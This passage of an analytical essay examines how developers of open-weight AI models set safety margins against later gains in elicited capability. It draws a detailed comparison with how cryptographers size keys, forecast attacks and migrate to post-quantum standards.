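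The tiers also allow some models to be released without a safety margin. Suppose a single score measures danger, and the best open model scores 60, the leading closed model scores 80, and the red line is at 70. A new model that scores 68 is L2. It passes the red-line analysis, and the reported rules don't require a margin at L2, so it would cross the line if its score later rose by three points. The explicit margin requirement begins at 80, which is already over the line, so no model it applies to could meet it. The requirement works as intended only if the red line is above the leading closed models. That is doubtful in cybersecurity, given that Anthropic considered one of its own models too dangerous for general release in April 2026. DeepSeek's committee could fix this by requiring a margin at L2 as well.

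Like any comparison with what is already available, L1 becomes easier to qualify for as other companies release higher-scoring models. If another company publishes a model that scores 75, a DeepSeek model scoring 74 becomes L1 and skips the red-line analysis. The policy partly addresses this. According to 程, evaluators must record a model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk, along with the severity and likelihood of the harm and the sources of uncertainty. This documents the total effect of a series of small increases in risk but doesn't oblige anyone to stop them.

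### What other margins are measured in

Two companies that host their models have expressed their safety buffers partly as amounts of progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2024 called for a full new assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as extra computation. Testers also had to forecast informally whether elicitation improvements would raise the results before the next round. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Its early-warning tests were supposed to leave enough buffer to cover the gap between rounds.

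Only the parts about elicitation apply to fixed weights, since effective compute mainly measures the training of new models. The time limits also suit open releases poorly, because a publisher that gets a bad result after six months can't withdraw the model as a host can. A six-month margin may therefore be enough for a host but far too little for a publisher.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to specifying what a margin has to cover. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to a margin that allows for capability improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out everything a model could do, and safeguards that attackers get around. Their tests must draw out as much from the model as realistic attackers could, and their safeguards must suit the way they distribute it. Each developer decides how large its margin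 should be. The code also reflects the marginal view in one respect, because its commitment on protecting weights from theft doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that people can already download.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as crossing the threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Developers should make an overall judgement about how much lower, considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it enables, and how well society could withstand the harm.

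The framework reasonably considers the resilience of "the receiving society at the time of release", but this is hard to apply to published weights, which reach every country, including the least prepared, and remain there after conditions change. The framework's rules for repeating tests have a similar limit. They call for new tests after material changes in training data, post-training methods, tools or the mode of release. A developer can act on such changes before publication, but when outsiders make them to a published model, the developer can only use a new test to find out what it has already released.

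| Source of the margin | Unit | Period it covers | Basis for its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss study | Test scores relative to o3 | None stated | o3's earlier rating as below High |
| DeepSeek's policy | Gap between remaining risk and red line | None reported | Expert judgement |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Effective compute; months of better elicitation | Until the next full assessment | Company judgement and informal forecasts |
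| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Effective compute; months of fine-tuning progress | Until the next round of tests | Company judgement |
| EU code of practice | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | The developer's account of its uncertainties |
| Tse and colleagues | A lower threshold than for hosted models | None fixed | Overall judgement of four factors |

The margins that specify a period of time were all set by companies that keep control of their models. No one in the table has set a period for public weights, where it matters most.

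### A lower bound on a later worst case

Critics of worst-case testing object that the worst case a developer finds today is only a lower bound on the worst case later. Tse and colleagues overstate the value of such tests when they write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on what attackers could extract. Fine-tuning often gets more out of a model than prompting does, so testing with it may give a rough upper bound for attackers who only write prompts, but not for people who fine-tune the same model next year with better methods.

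Advocates reply that a margin exists to cover the difference. To see what this requires, let m be the worst result the developer found and L the red line, so that the margin is L − m. Let u be the capability that the testers missed on the day, and g(T) the growth in elicited capability over the following T years, on the same budget. The model stays below the red line for T years only if

L − m > u + g(T)

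The margin therefore has to cover both u and g(T). If a developer bases it only on uncertainty in its tests, such as that from small samples and noisy scores, the margin covers part of u and none of g(T).

Suppose the red line is at 60 and the worst result is 45, which leaves a margin of 15. The testers missed 5 points, so 10 remain for growth. If elicitation adds 4 points a year, the model reaches the red line after two and a half years. If it adds 10, the margin lasts one year. But if it adds 4 points in the first year, 2 in the second, 1 in the third and so on, the total never reaches 8 and the model never crosses. The same margin can thus last a year or for ever, depending on how elicitation improves. (These numbers are also invented.)

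The reply is therefore sound in principle, but a developer can apply it only with some evidence about g(T) and a value for T. Without them, a developer who claims to have kept a margin has shown little more than that the model was below the threshold on the day of the test.

The way a test is scored can also make a margin look wider than it is. If an attack has 30 steps and fails when any step fails, a model that gets each step right 85% of the time completes the attack in less than 1% of attempts (0.85³⁰). If better scaffolding raises its reliability to 95% per step, it succeeds 21% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 55% of the time. A developer that tried the first model on five such attacks would almost certainly record a zero, which would not show how close the model was to succeeding. OpenAI's zeros on the simulated networks have this problem. Giving models hints, as the researchers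 did, partly solves it by showing how much of an attack a model can do once it is helped past an obstacle, but scores for individual steps would show more.

However, a worst-case test can already include some margin that nobody has counted. OpenAI used its most effective in-house reinforcement learning techniques, which outsiders may not have had in August 2025. The researchers also noted that building some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. If public methods take a year to catch up with a developer's private ones, a test with the private ones already covers part of that year's growth in the hazard. This margin is larger for a leading laboratory than for a company whose methods are already public, and it doesn't cover tools that nobody has built yet.

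Developers could get better evidence about how hazards grow by attacking old models again. If OpenAI repeated its tests on gpt-oss now, with current methods and the same budget, the rise in the scores would reflect both 16 months of progress and anything the researchers had missed the first time. Developers would not need to separate the two, because the margin has to cover both. Results for a dozen models of different sizes and training histories would give a range, and a cautious developer could set its margin near the top. Past growth might still be a poor guide for models that accept new kinds of input or connect to new tools.

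A wide margin can also block harmless models. With a red line at 60, a developer that insists on 25 points withholds every model whose worst result is above 35, including many that would never have become dangerous. This mostly hurts the researchers, small companies and users with private data who depend on open weights. How much of this harm is justified depends on how long the margin has to last, so the developer has to choose T before choosing the margin, much as cryptographers decide how long a secret must stay safe before choosing a key length.

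## How cryptographers decide how long a system must last

Anyone who intercepts an encrypted message can keep a copy and attack it years later with faster computers and better methods. The sender can't recall the copy, just as a developer can't recall published weights. Cryptographers therefore first decide how long the protection must last, then how strong to make it.

How long a system must last depends on how long the information it protects must stay secret. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) gives several examples. A bank transfer is exposed only briefly, and a company's strategic plans stay sensitive for a few years. The formula for a drug or a soft drink may need protection for decades, and a medical record for the patient's whole life.

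### Security in bits

A cipher scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of bits (ones and zeros) that the sender and receiver share. If the cipher has no weaknesses, an attacker can only try one key after another, which is called a brute-force attack. A key of b bits has 2^b possible values, and on average the attacker finds the right one after trying half of them. Each extra bit therefore doubles the attacker's work, and ten extra bits multiply it by 1,024.

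Blaze and colleagues estimated that in late 1995 an attacker with $300,000 of custom-made chips could find a 40-bit key in 0.18 seconds. The same chips would need about three hours to find a 56-bit key, because the 16 extra bits multiply the work by 2^16, or 65,536. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had introduced in 1977, used 56-bit keys.

The user pays almost nothing for this. Encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key.

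Cryptographers also use bits to compare systems of different kinds. A system has s bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^s operations. For a good cipher, s is the length of the key. Other systems have known shortcuts, so they need much longer keys to reach the same strength.

Key length is only an upper limit on a cipher's strength, because somebody may find a faster attack than trying every key. It may therefore make the defender look safer than they are, as may the result of a worst-case test on an open model.

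### Seventy-five bits for 1996 and ninety for twenty years

Blaze and his six co-authors worked out how long a key had to be to resist different attackers.

| Attacker | Budget | Time to find a 56-bit key in late 1995 | Key length needed then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hacker | $400 | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 3 hours | 60 bits |
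| Big company | $10 million | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

The cryptographers planned for attacks by the intelligence agency. A 75-bit key has 2^19 times as many possible values as a 56-bit key, so the time the agency needs to find a key rises from 12 seconds to about 70 days. It could then find only five keys a year, at about $19 million each, and few secrets are worth that much to an attacker.

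But 75 bits would protect a secret only against the computers of 1996. Blaze and colleagues wanted data to stay safe for 20 years, because encryption equipment stays in use for a long time and the secrets it protects can last even longer. They assumed that the computing power available for a given price would double every 18 months, a popular version of Moore's law. That gives about 13.3 doublings in 20 years, and each doubling cancels one bit of the key. They rounded this up to 14 bits, added it to 75 to get 89, and recommended at least 90.

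In 1996, the agency would have needed more than 6,000 years to search for a 90-bit key. If the forecast was right, the same budget would buy about 10,000 times as much computing by 2016, and the search would take seven or eight months. The extra 15 bits were meant to make the key about as safe at the end of the 20 years as a 75-bit key had been at the start.

### A rule for any year

In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul (2001) give a rule for choosing a key length for every year up to 2050. They first had to decide how much security is enough. Blaze and colleagues had answered this by listing attackers and their budgets, but according to the paper's summary version, an organisation's attackers are very difficult to identify and their power is even harder to gauge. Lenstra and Verheul instead chose a level of security that businesses had already accepted. The government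 had planned to review DES every five years after 1977, so they assumed that its 56-bit keys were enough for commercial use until 1982. They did not assume that DES was safe from a well-funded government agency at that time.

They then estimated how fast attackers would gain on a key. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, attackers gain 12/18 of a bit a year. Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that attackers' budgets would double every ten years, in line with the growth of the US economy in current dollars, which adds another 1/10 of a bit. The key length b needed until year y is therefore

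b(y) = 56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10)

For 2026, 44 years after the starting date, better hardware adds 29.3 bits and larger budgets add 4.4, bringing the total to 89.7, or 90 rounded up.

Both papers arrive at 90 bits, but for dates about ten years apart. For 2016, Lenstra and Verheul's rule gives only 83 bits. The two growth forecasts are nearly the same, so the gap comes mainly from the starting points. For 1996, the rule gives 67 bits, while Blaze and colleagues' figure is 75. Blaze and colleagues were planning for attacks by a rich intelligence agency, whereas Lenstra and Verheul were extending the level of security that ordinary businesses had accepted in 1982.

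Lenstra and Verheul expected people to disagree about the starting point and made it easy to change. For example, a company that was happy to rely on DES until 1995 can use the key length listed for 13 years earlier, so for 2026 it would use the 2013 figure of 80 bits. It does not have to change the forecast of hardware or budgets. Developers of open models could likewise separate the judgement of how much risk to accept, which sets the red line, from the forecast of how fast attackers will improve. People with different red lines can share the same forecast.

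### An allowance for better methods

The closest counterpart in cryptography to better elicitation is better methods of factoring.

The security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on how hard factoring is. Each user of RSA publishes a very large number, made by multiplying two large primes, and anyone who can find the primes can read that user's messages. Mathematicians have found ways to do this that are much faster than trying every prime. Lenstra and Verheul list 15 developments between the early 1970s and 2000 that each made factoring or a related problem substantially easier. Over about 25 years, these improvements helped attackers roughly as much as faster hardware did.

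Lenstra and Verheul assumed that this would continue, so that better methods alone would halve the effort of breaking a given RSA key every 18 months. Attackers therefore gain two-thirds of a bit a year against RSA from hardware, a tenth of a bit from budgets and another two-thirds from methods. Over ten years, they gain a factor of about 200 against a cipher but about 20,000 against RSA.

To turn this into a key length, Lenstra and Verheul first calculated how much computation would be out of an attacker's reach in year y:

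W(y) = 500,000 × 2^((y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10))

The unit is the Mips year, the amount of computing that one reference machine, the VAX 11/780, does in a year. Breaking DES takes about 500,000 of these. They then used a standard formula for how the effort of factoring grows with the length k of the number in bits:

F(k) = exp(1.9229 × (ln 2^k)^(1/3) × (ln ln 2^k)^(2/3))

Researchers had factored a 512-bit number in 1999 with just under 10,000 Mips years of computing, which gave a fixed point for the scale. An RSA key is long enough for year y if

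F(k) / F(512) ≥ W(y) × 2^((y − 1999) × 12/18) / 10,000

The second factor on the right is the allowance for better methods. For 2026 it is 2^18, or 262,144, and the shortest acceptable key has 2,236 bits. Without the allowance, the minimum would be about 1,530 bits, so nearly a third of the recommended length protects against mathematics that nobody had yet worked out in 1999.

Lenstra and Verheul had some evidence that progress was steady enough to extrapolate. Their recommendations hardly changed when they replaced the 1999 factorisation with one from 1994 or 1988. But they used different allowances for systems with different histories.

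| System | Progress in attacks before 2001 | Allowance for future progress | Key length for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | Nothing much faster than brute force against DES | None; users replace a cipher if someone finds a shortcut | 90 bits |
| RSA | Steady for about 25 years | Effort halves every 18 months | 2,236 bits |
| Elliptic curves, another basis for public-key encryption | No substantial progress against well-chosen curves | None, or the same as for RSA | 170 or 205 bits |

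For elliptic curves, they gave both figures and let readers choose a value between them. They also feared that any real advance against these systems might break them completely, so that even the longer key would not help.

Developers could base a similar allowance for elicitation on repeated attacks on old models. The RSA case suggests that this works best when progress comes from many small and fairly independent improvements. A good estimate may also need a long history. Lenstra and Verheul had about 25 years of factoring research, whereas gpt-oss has been public for only 16 months. And while users can replace a cipher if someone finds a shortcut, developers can't replace weights that people have already downloaded.

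Lenstra and Verheul also warned against assuming that published attacks are the best anyone could do. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener presented a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in 3.5 hours. Someone congratulated him and offered a similar machine for 15% less, adding that it was five years old. A margin has to cover the methods attackers already have in secret and those they will discover later.

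### NIST's strength categories and end dates

The US government's current guidance comes from NIST, whose main document on managing keys dates from 2020. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) is a December 2025 draft revision of it. According to Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*, the 2020 version applies until NIST finalises the new one.

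Earlier versions gave every system a single strength, such as 112 or 128 bits. Barker and Barker explain that new attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have called this approach into question. Quantum computers can solve certain problems, including factoring, much faster than ordinary computers can. The draft therefore adds five categories, which NIST first used in a competition for systems that can resist quantum computers. Each category sets the minimum resources an attack must require, measured against a known task.

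| Category | An attack must need at least the resources for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding a 128-bit cipher key | AES-128 |
| 2 | Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash function | SHA-256 |
| 3 | Finding a 192-bit cipher key | AES-192 |
| 4 | Finding a collision in a 384-bit hash function | SHA3-384 |
| 5 | Finding a 256-bit cipher key | AES-256 |

AES is the cipher that replaced DES. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and a collision is a pair of inputs with the same fingerprint.

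A 3,072-bit RSA key has 128 bits of security against ordinary computers, the same as AES-128. But it doesn't qualify even for category 1, because a quantum computer could break it with far fewer resources than a search for an AES-128 key would need. Even a 15,360-bit RSA key, which matches AES-256 against ordinary computers, doesn't qualify. So two systems that are equally strong against today's attacks can differ greatly in strength against a new kind. Similarly, two AI models with equal scores at release can score differently once a new tool appears.

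Barker and Barker removed the end dates from their draft and refer readers to a companion document, *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*. Barker and Roginsky (2024) drafted its latest revision. Federal agencies currently need at least 112 bits of security to protect new data. The 2024 draft would raise the minimum to 128 bits for ciphers and hash functions from 1 January 2031. RSA and elliptic curves have a separate timetable. NIST will disallow them after 2035 because of quantum computers, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026).

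An end date applies to the data as well as to the equipment. Barker and Barker give the example of a cipher expected to be secure until the end of 2050. If a file has to stay secret for ten years, its owner should stop using that cipher for such files at the end of 2040. The end date may come sooner than expected if someone discovers a weakness or computing power grows unexpectedly fast. The owner can then protect new files with something stronger, but should assume that attackers may have saved copies of any encrypted files they had access to.

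These minimums are well above what Lenstra and Verheul's rule requires. Under that rule, a 112-bit cipher key would be long enough until about 2055, and a 128-bit key until about 2075. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) shows that Germany and France already recommend at least 128 bits. That is 38 bits more than the rule requires for 2026, so a brute-force attacker would have to do about 275 billion times as much work.

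### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasts of brute-force attacks on DES were good enough to plan with. When the government adopted the cipher in the 1970s, many people expected technology to make a 56-bit key very vulnerable before the end of the century. A 1980 estimate put the price of a machine that could find a key in two days at $50 million. Lenstra and Verheul tested their assumption about hardware by applying it to that estimate. It predicted that a $1 million machine in 1993 would take about six hours, close to the 3.5 hours of Wiener's design.

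The prediction was less accurate for the machine that engineers actually built in 1998. It cost $130,000 and needed 112 hours to find a key, whereas the extrapolation gives 4.6 hours. Lenstra and Verheul attribute the difference to the project's small scale, since doubling the budget would have made the machine four times as fast. The error, a factor of 24, is equivalent to less than five bits of key length, or about seven years of hardware growth. It was also on the safe side, because the attackers were weaker than predicted. The basic warning from the 1970s was right, as DES had become cheap to break before 2000.

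The best-known failure is a 1977 estimate by Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. That year *Scientific American* challenged readers to factor a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. Volunteers did so in 1994 by combining the spare time of many computers. Lenstra and Verheul put the work at less than 5,000 Mips years. Doubling computing power every 18 months for 17 years multiplies it by about 2,600, which would have reduced Rivest's estimate only to about 15 trillion years.

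New mathematics explains only part of the difference, because the estimate was too high even for the methods of 1977. When Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA in a 1978 paper, they estimated that factoring a much harder number, with 200 digits, would take about 4 billion years. They recommended numbers of that size to leave a margin for future developments. Researchers first factored a 200-digit RSA challenge number in 2005, so numbers of the recommended size lasted 27 years even though factoring methods improved enormously.

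No margin of that kind would have saved SIKE, a system designed to resist quantum computers. In July 2022, it was still a candidate in NIST's competition, but within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a 1997 theorem from a different branch of mathematics. The attack broke the largest version in less than a day, so longer keys would have given users very little extra time.

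Lenstra and Verheul warned in 2001 that "a single bright idea" might make a popular system useless. As examples, they cited a new type of attack that had wiped out a popular family of systems in the 1980s and a special class of elliptic curves that three groups of researchers had independently broken. But their key lengths included no protection against such an idea. They also left out quantum computers, because it was unclear whether anyone could build one.

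Estimates of the quantum computer needed to break RSA have since fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that a machine with 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could factor a 2,048-bit number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to less than one million qubits running for less than a week, without assuming better qubits. Part of the saving comes from letting the machine run for longer. The rest comes from better ways of using the same kind of hardware, which closely resembles better elicitation from fixed weights.

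### Protection against an idea nobody has had yet

Cryptographers could plan for faster hardware by extending a trend. They also had some success planning for better factoring methods, because those improved in many steps. They rely on wide margins and cautious designs to guard against unexpected ideas.

Blaze and colleagues called their own assumption that ciphers have no shortcuts "rash", and noted that prudent designers might make keys two or three times as long as brute force alone requires. The extra length protects against new ideas that reduce the work of an attack by a limited amount. If an idea cut the work by a factor of a million, for example, a 128-bit key would lose about 20 bits of security, and the remaining 108 or so would still be more than Lenstra and Verheul's rule requires for 2026.

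A wide margin doesn't help if a new mathematical idea breaks the whole system, as happened to SIKE. Cautious users therefore prefer designs that many experts have attacked for years without success, and they limit what any one failure can expose. Barker and Barker recommend using each key only briefly and for a limited amount of data, so that an attacker who finds one key can't read everything. A publisher of weights can't limit the damage this way, because every copy of the model has the same capabilities.

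Copying the size of cryptographers' margins would also be a mistake. Cryptographers can make an attack billions of times harder than necessary because longer keys burden users so little. A wide margin on an open model can mean withholding it from honest users.

The way cryptographers measure a margin may be more useful to developers than its size. Bits measure how much work an attacker has to do, so cheaper hardware and better methods both reduce the same number. A score on a test of dangerous capability doesn't have this property. But a developer could estimate what it would cost an attacker to bring the model up to the red line. Suppose the cost is $64 million today, and the developer considers the risk acceptable as long as it stays above $1 million. The margin is then a factor of 64, or six bits. If computation halves in price every 18 months and better methods halve the cost again every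 year, attackers gain 12/18 + 1, or about 1.7, bits a year, and the margin lasts about 3.6 years. (These figures are invented.)

To do this for a real model, a developer would have to estimate the cost of an attack that nobody has carried out. The calculation also assumes that the cost falls gradually. If someone released a tool that supplied the ability the model lacked, the cost could drop from $64 million to almost nothing in a day.

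## How cryptographers replace a system before it breaks

Every security margin runs out eventually, so cryptographers also plan to replace a system while it still works. Replacing it takes years, because the same algorithm may be built into browsers, bank terminals, identity cards and satellites. They have to decide when to start, usually without knowing when the system will be broken.

### Mosca's inequality

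Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must migrate to new encryption before anyone builds a large quantum computer, and sooner still if their data needs long-term secrecy. Michele Mosca, a co-founder of the Institute for Quantum Computing in Canada, is known for a rule that compares three periods:

- x, the number of years the data must stay secret
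- y, the number of years the migration will take
- z, the number of years until someone can break the present system

Suppose files must stay secret for x years, migrating to a new system takes y years, and the old system will be broken in z years. People keep using the old system until the migration is finished, so the last file they encrypt with it dates from year y and must stay secret until year x + y. If x + y > z, the break comes before then, and anyone who kept a copy of the file can read it too early.

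Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 7, and the encryption is broken in 12. The secrecy and migration periods add up to 17 years, which is more than 12, so some records will be exposed even though the hospital finishes migrating five years before the break. Files from the first two years are no longer sensitive by year 12, but those from the next five still are, and an attacker can read them. To prevent this, the hospital would have to finish migrating within two years (z − x). If the records had to stay secret for 15 years, even an instant migration would be too late to protect files sent during the previous three.

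In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, the attacker records encrypted traffic today and waits for a way to read it. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting encrypted communications. As with downloaded weights, nobody can recall the copies, so the deadline falls x years before attackers can decrypt them.

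Digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or software update, are usually less urgent to replace. Someone who learns to forge them in year 12 can't deceive a browser that checked a website in year 5. For most signatures x is therefore close to zero, and the migration only has to finish before the break. The main exception is equipment that can check only one kind of signature for its whole life.

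### The odds in 2015 and now

Nobody knows z, so an organisation can only estimate its chance of trouble. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would be able to break 2,048-bit RSA by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. An organisation that needed ten years to migrate and six more years of secrecy therefore faced an even chance of trouble. Inside Quantum Technology's *Now is the Time to Reengineer Cryptography in Advance of Quantum Computing* also cites the 2026 estimate.

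With less than a month of 2026 left, nobody has publicly broken 2,048-bit RSA. That fits Mosca's estimate of a one-in-seven chance by 2026, but a single outcome is only weak evidence that the estimate was right. If the break hasn't happened by the end of 2026, his two figures imply that the chance of it happening by 2031 is (1/2 − 1/7) / (1 − 1/7) = 5/12, or about 42%.

Other experts have given similar dates. Bernstein (2026), a cryptographer, recalled estimating in 2023 that there was an even chance of a secret quantum computer breaking 2,048-bit RSA by 2029, and of a public one doing so by 2032. He also warned that forecasters often overlook better algorithms. Quantum hardware is still far from breaking 2,048-bit RSA. In 2025, Gidney cut the estimated requirement to fewer than a million qubits, but Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* noted that machines with suitable error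 rates had only about 100 to 1,000 at the time. In 2026, a design for a different kind of machine lowered the estimate to as few as 10,000 atoms, but nobody has built that machine either.

The break may also come from mathematics that needs no quantum computer. On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The government did not name the algorithms.

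Soghoian (2026) collects outsiders' conclusions in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, infers from the NSA's guidance that ordinary computers may be able to attack 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, the most common of these curves, was broken. He added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They can call a system broken if an attack on it is faster than it should be, even if nobody has the computing power to run that attack. Neither claim is confirmed. If they are right, forecasts of quantum hardware were the wrong way to estimate z for these curves.

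### From an open competition to a ban

The current migration began in 2016, when NIST asked cryptographers everywhere to propose systems that could resist quantum computers. It published 69 proposals the next year and invited everyone to attack them. Dustin Moody, who leads the work at NIST, said that every round of evaluation had removed at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*). SIKE was removed this way, and so was Rainbow, a signature system that had reached the final round before Ward Beullens showed in 2022 that a laptop could recover a key for its smallest version in about 53 hours.

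In August 2024, NIST published its first three standards:

- **FIPS 203** describes ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network. They then use that key with an ordinary cipher such as AES.
- **FIPS 204** describes ML-DSA, a system for digital signatures.
- **FIPS 205** describes SLH-DSA, another signature system, whose security depends on hash functions.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA gives users an alternative if someone finds a weakness in lattice-based schemes. NIST is still looking for other alternatives. In May 2026, it reported on the second round of a further competition for signatures (NIST, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

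Once there is a standard, each organisation has to find out where it uses the old algorithms. The NSA's six-step list begins with such an inventory (R Street Institute, *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?*, 2026). This can be slow, because much of the encryption is inside products bought from other suppliers. An upgrade may have to wait until those suppliers update their software libraries, security hardware and digital certificates, and the new versions work together (Pogorelec, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026).

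Many organisations then run the old and new systems side by side, an arrangement called a hybrid. Two computers agree on one secret with elliptic curves and another with ML-KEM, and mix them into a single key. If the mixing is sound, an attacker has to break both systems to find the key. A hybrid therefore protects recorded traffic against a future quantum computer without making users depend entirely on a new algorithm. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, and Signal and iMessage use it too. The new signatures are less common, partly because attackers can't collect signatures now and exploit them later.

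The value of this caution became clear on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the type of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that using it against even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Earlier attacks need much less work, and even those are far beyond what anyone can carry out. The result still matters because it shows that if designers scaled such systems up in a certain way, their security would grow much more slowly than expected.

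The group expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the migration, since a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources. It also encourages hybrids of systems based on different mathematics. Ryan thinks that users who rush to change their keys now are more likely to lose secrets through a mistake than through the attack.

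The last step is to withdraw the old algorithms. NIST first marks an algorithm as deprecated, which, according to Encryption Consulting, means its use is discouraged but still permitted with restrictions. Later, NIST disallows it, and systems that follow the agency's standards may no longer use it. The interval gives slow users time to finish switching and gives buyers notice not to choose the old algorithm for new equipment.

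### Deadlines from 2027 to 2035

NIST set out its timetable in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which replaced a 2024 draft. Other authorities have their own dates.

| Authority | First steps | Priority systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, October 2026 | Use the 2024 standards | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated after 2030 | Disallowed after 2035 |
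| US executive order, June 2026 | Agencies submit migration plans | New key agreement by the end of 2030, new signatures by 2031 | 2035 |
| NSA, for military and classified systems | New purchases must resist quantum computers from 1 January 2027 | Private-network (VPN) products use only the new algorithms by 2030 | 2035 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025 | Inventory and plan by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
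| EU roadmap, 2025 | Member states start by the end of 2026 | High-risk systems by the end of 2030 | As many as feasible by 2035 |

Several of these dates became stricter in 2026. In June, the president's order set the 2030 and 2031 deadlines for the most important federal systems, where the general target had been 2035. The White House budget office's memorandum *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (OMB, 2026) gave agencies 120 days to submit their plans. In October, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), NIST extended deprecation to RSA and elliptic curves of every approved key size. The draft would have deprecated only the weaker keys after 2030 and left stronger ones acceptable until the ban. Mike Gardiner, replying to Moody's forum post *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024), had called it odd to keep using something as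 acceptable until a few months before NIST disallowed it.

Even the October timetable may not last. On 3 December NIST (2026) called it "both prudent and urgent" to reconsider how long the old algorithms will remain adequate, and Johnson reports that the agency is planning a faster timetable. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up their plans, but still advised most users to take a measured approach.

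### Twenty-five years to retire SHA-1

The retirement of SHA-1, a hash function that the US government introduced in 1995, shows how long users can take to act on a warning. A digital signature usually covers a short fingerprint of the file rather than the file itself. If an attacker can make two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, such as a harmless contract and a fraudulent one, a signature on the first is also valid for the second.

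A SHA-1 fingerprint has 160 bits, so an attacker who compares many files with each other should need about 2^80 attempts to find a matching pair. The table shows what happened after mathematicians found a shortcut.

| Date | Event | Years after the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announce an attack that needs about 2^69 attempts | 0 |
| 2006 | NIST tells federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures by the end of 2010 | 1 |
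| 2011 | NIST formally deprecates SHA-1 for signatures and sets a ban for the end of 2013 | 6 |
| February 2017 | Researchers at Google and CWI Amsterdam produce two different PDF files with the same fingerprint | 12 |
| December 2022 | NIST announces that all use must end by 31 December 2030 | 17 |
| End of 2030 | Final retirement | 25 |

The 2005 attack cut the work by a factor of about 2,000, but it remained theoretical because nobody could yet afford the remaining computation. The 2017 attack needed about 2^63 attempts, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single ordinary processor plus 110 years on a single graphics chip, so the researchers used many machines at once. Cheaper computing and better mathematics had made the attack practical, and anyone could download the pair of files it produced.

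Users could have switched much earlier, because NIST had published the replacement, SHA-2, in 2002, before the first attack. But in 2014 most websites' certificates still depended on SHA-1, and in November 2016 the security company Venafi found that about a third of websites still used it. In April 2005, after the warning, Linus Torvalds built SHA-1 into Git, now the most widely used program for tracking changes to software. Git still used it by default twenty years later, though with added checks for known attacks.

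Websites moved faster once browser makers threatened to reject their certificates. Google's Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities in January 2017, about a month before the collision. NIST's ban had applied only to the federal government, whereas a website that Chrome rejects loses visitors everywhere. Johnson reports that Chrome will also stop accepting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027 and will show visitors to affected sites a full-page warning.

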